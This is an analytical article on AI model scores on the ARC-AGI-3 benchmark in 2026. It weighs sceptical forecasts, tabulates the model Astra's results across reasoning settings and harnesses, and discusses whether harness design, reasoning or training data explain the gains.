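The sceptical views of 2025 have a mixed record. Ruthenis thought that models succeed only on problems close to examples they have stored. ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support him in March 2026, and its paper described reasoning models as limited to subjects covered in their training. The autumn scores count against the strict form of this view, unless developers trained their models on a huge range of similar games. If they did, he would be right about the mechanism, but developers would still have shown that they can cover a new kind of puzzle within months.

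Simple extrapolation gave a better forecast. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier and that the trend implied near-perfect scores by the end of the year. Astra reached near-perfect scores in September with the provider's context management.

Other sceptical claims remain open. Patel gave even odds that models would learn on the job as well as people by 2032, and results on games and 12-hour tasks do not show whether they will. The trick riddles that have fooled every new model test something different from ARC-AGI-3, which contains no language. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score does not prove human-level general intelligence.

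### What could have raised the scores

Some of the gain required no new training. Astra had the same weights for both of its September scores, so the harness accounts for the difference between them. ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
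| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although the low setting did worse than no reasoning. When Astra could keep its earlier work, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. For this model, keeping its earlier work mattered more than reasoning longer before each action. This is consistent with the complaint that models lose direction in long tasks, a problem that developers can partly fix in software.

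A better harness cannot explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% under standard conditions, so something about the model itself had improved. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5 had in July, though Astra could still work some things out in visible notes.

Larger models and more pre-training data did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1 between 2019 and 2024. According to the paper, even the latest models in March 2026 still did poorly on the test without a reasoning stage, while models that reason before answering did very well. This suggests that more text alone would not have closed the gap. But the reasoning models may also have trained more on similar puzzles, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

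The same is probably true of Astra. In the months before its release, developers also had more synthetic tasks, more computing power and more usage logs. Any of these could explain the rise in scores, so the rise alone cannot show which explanation is right.
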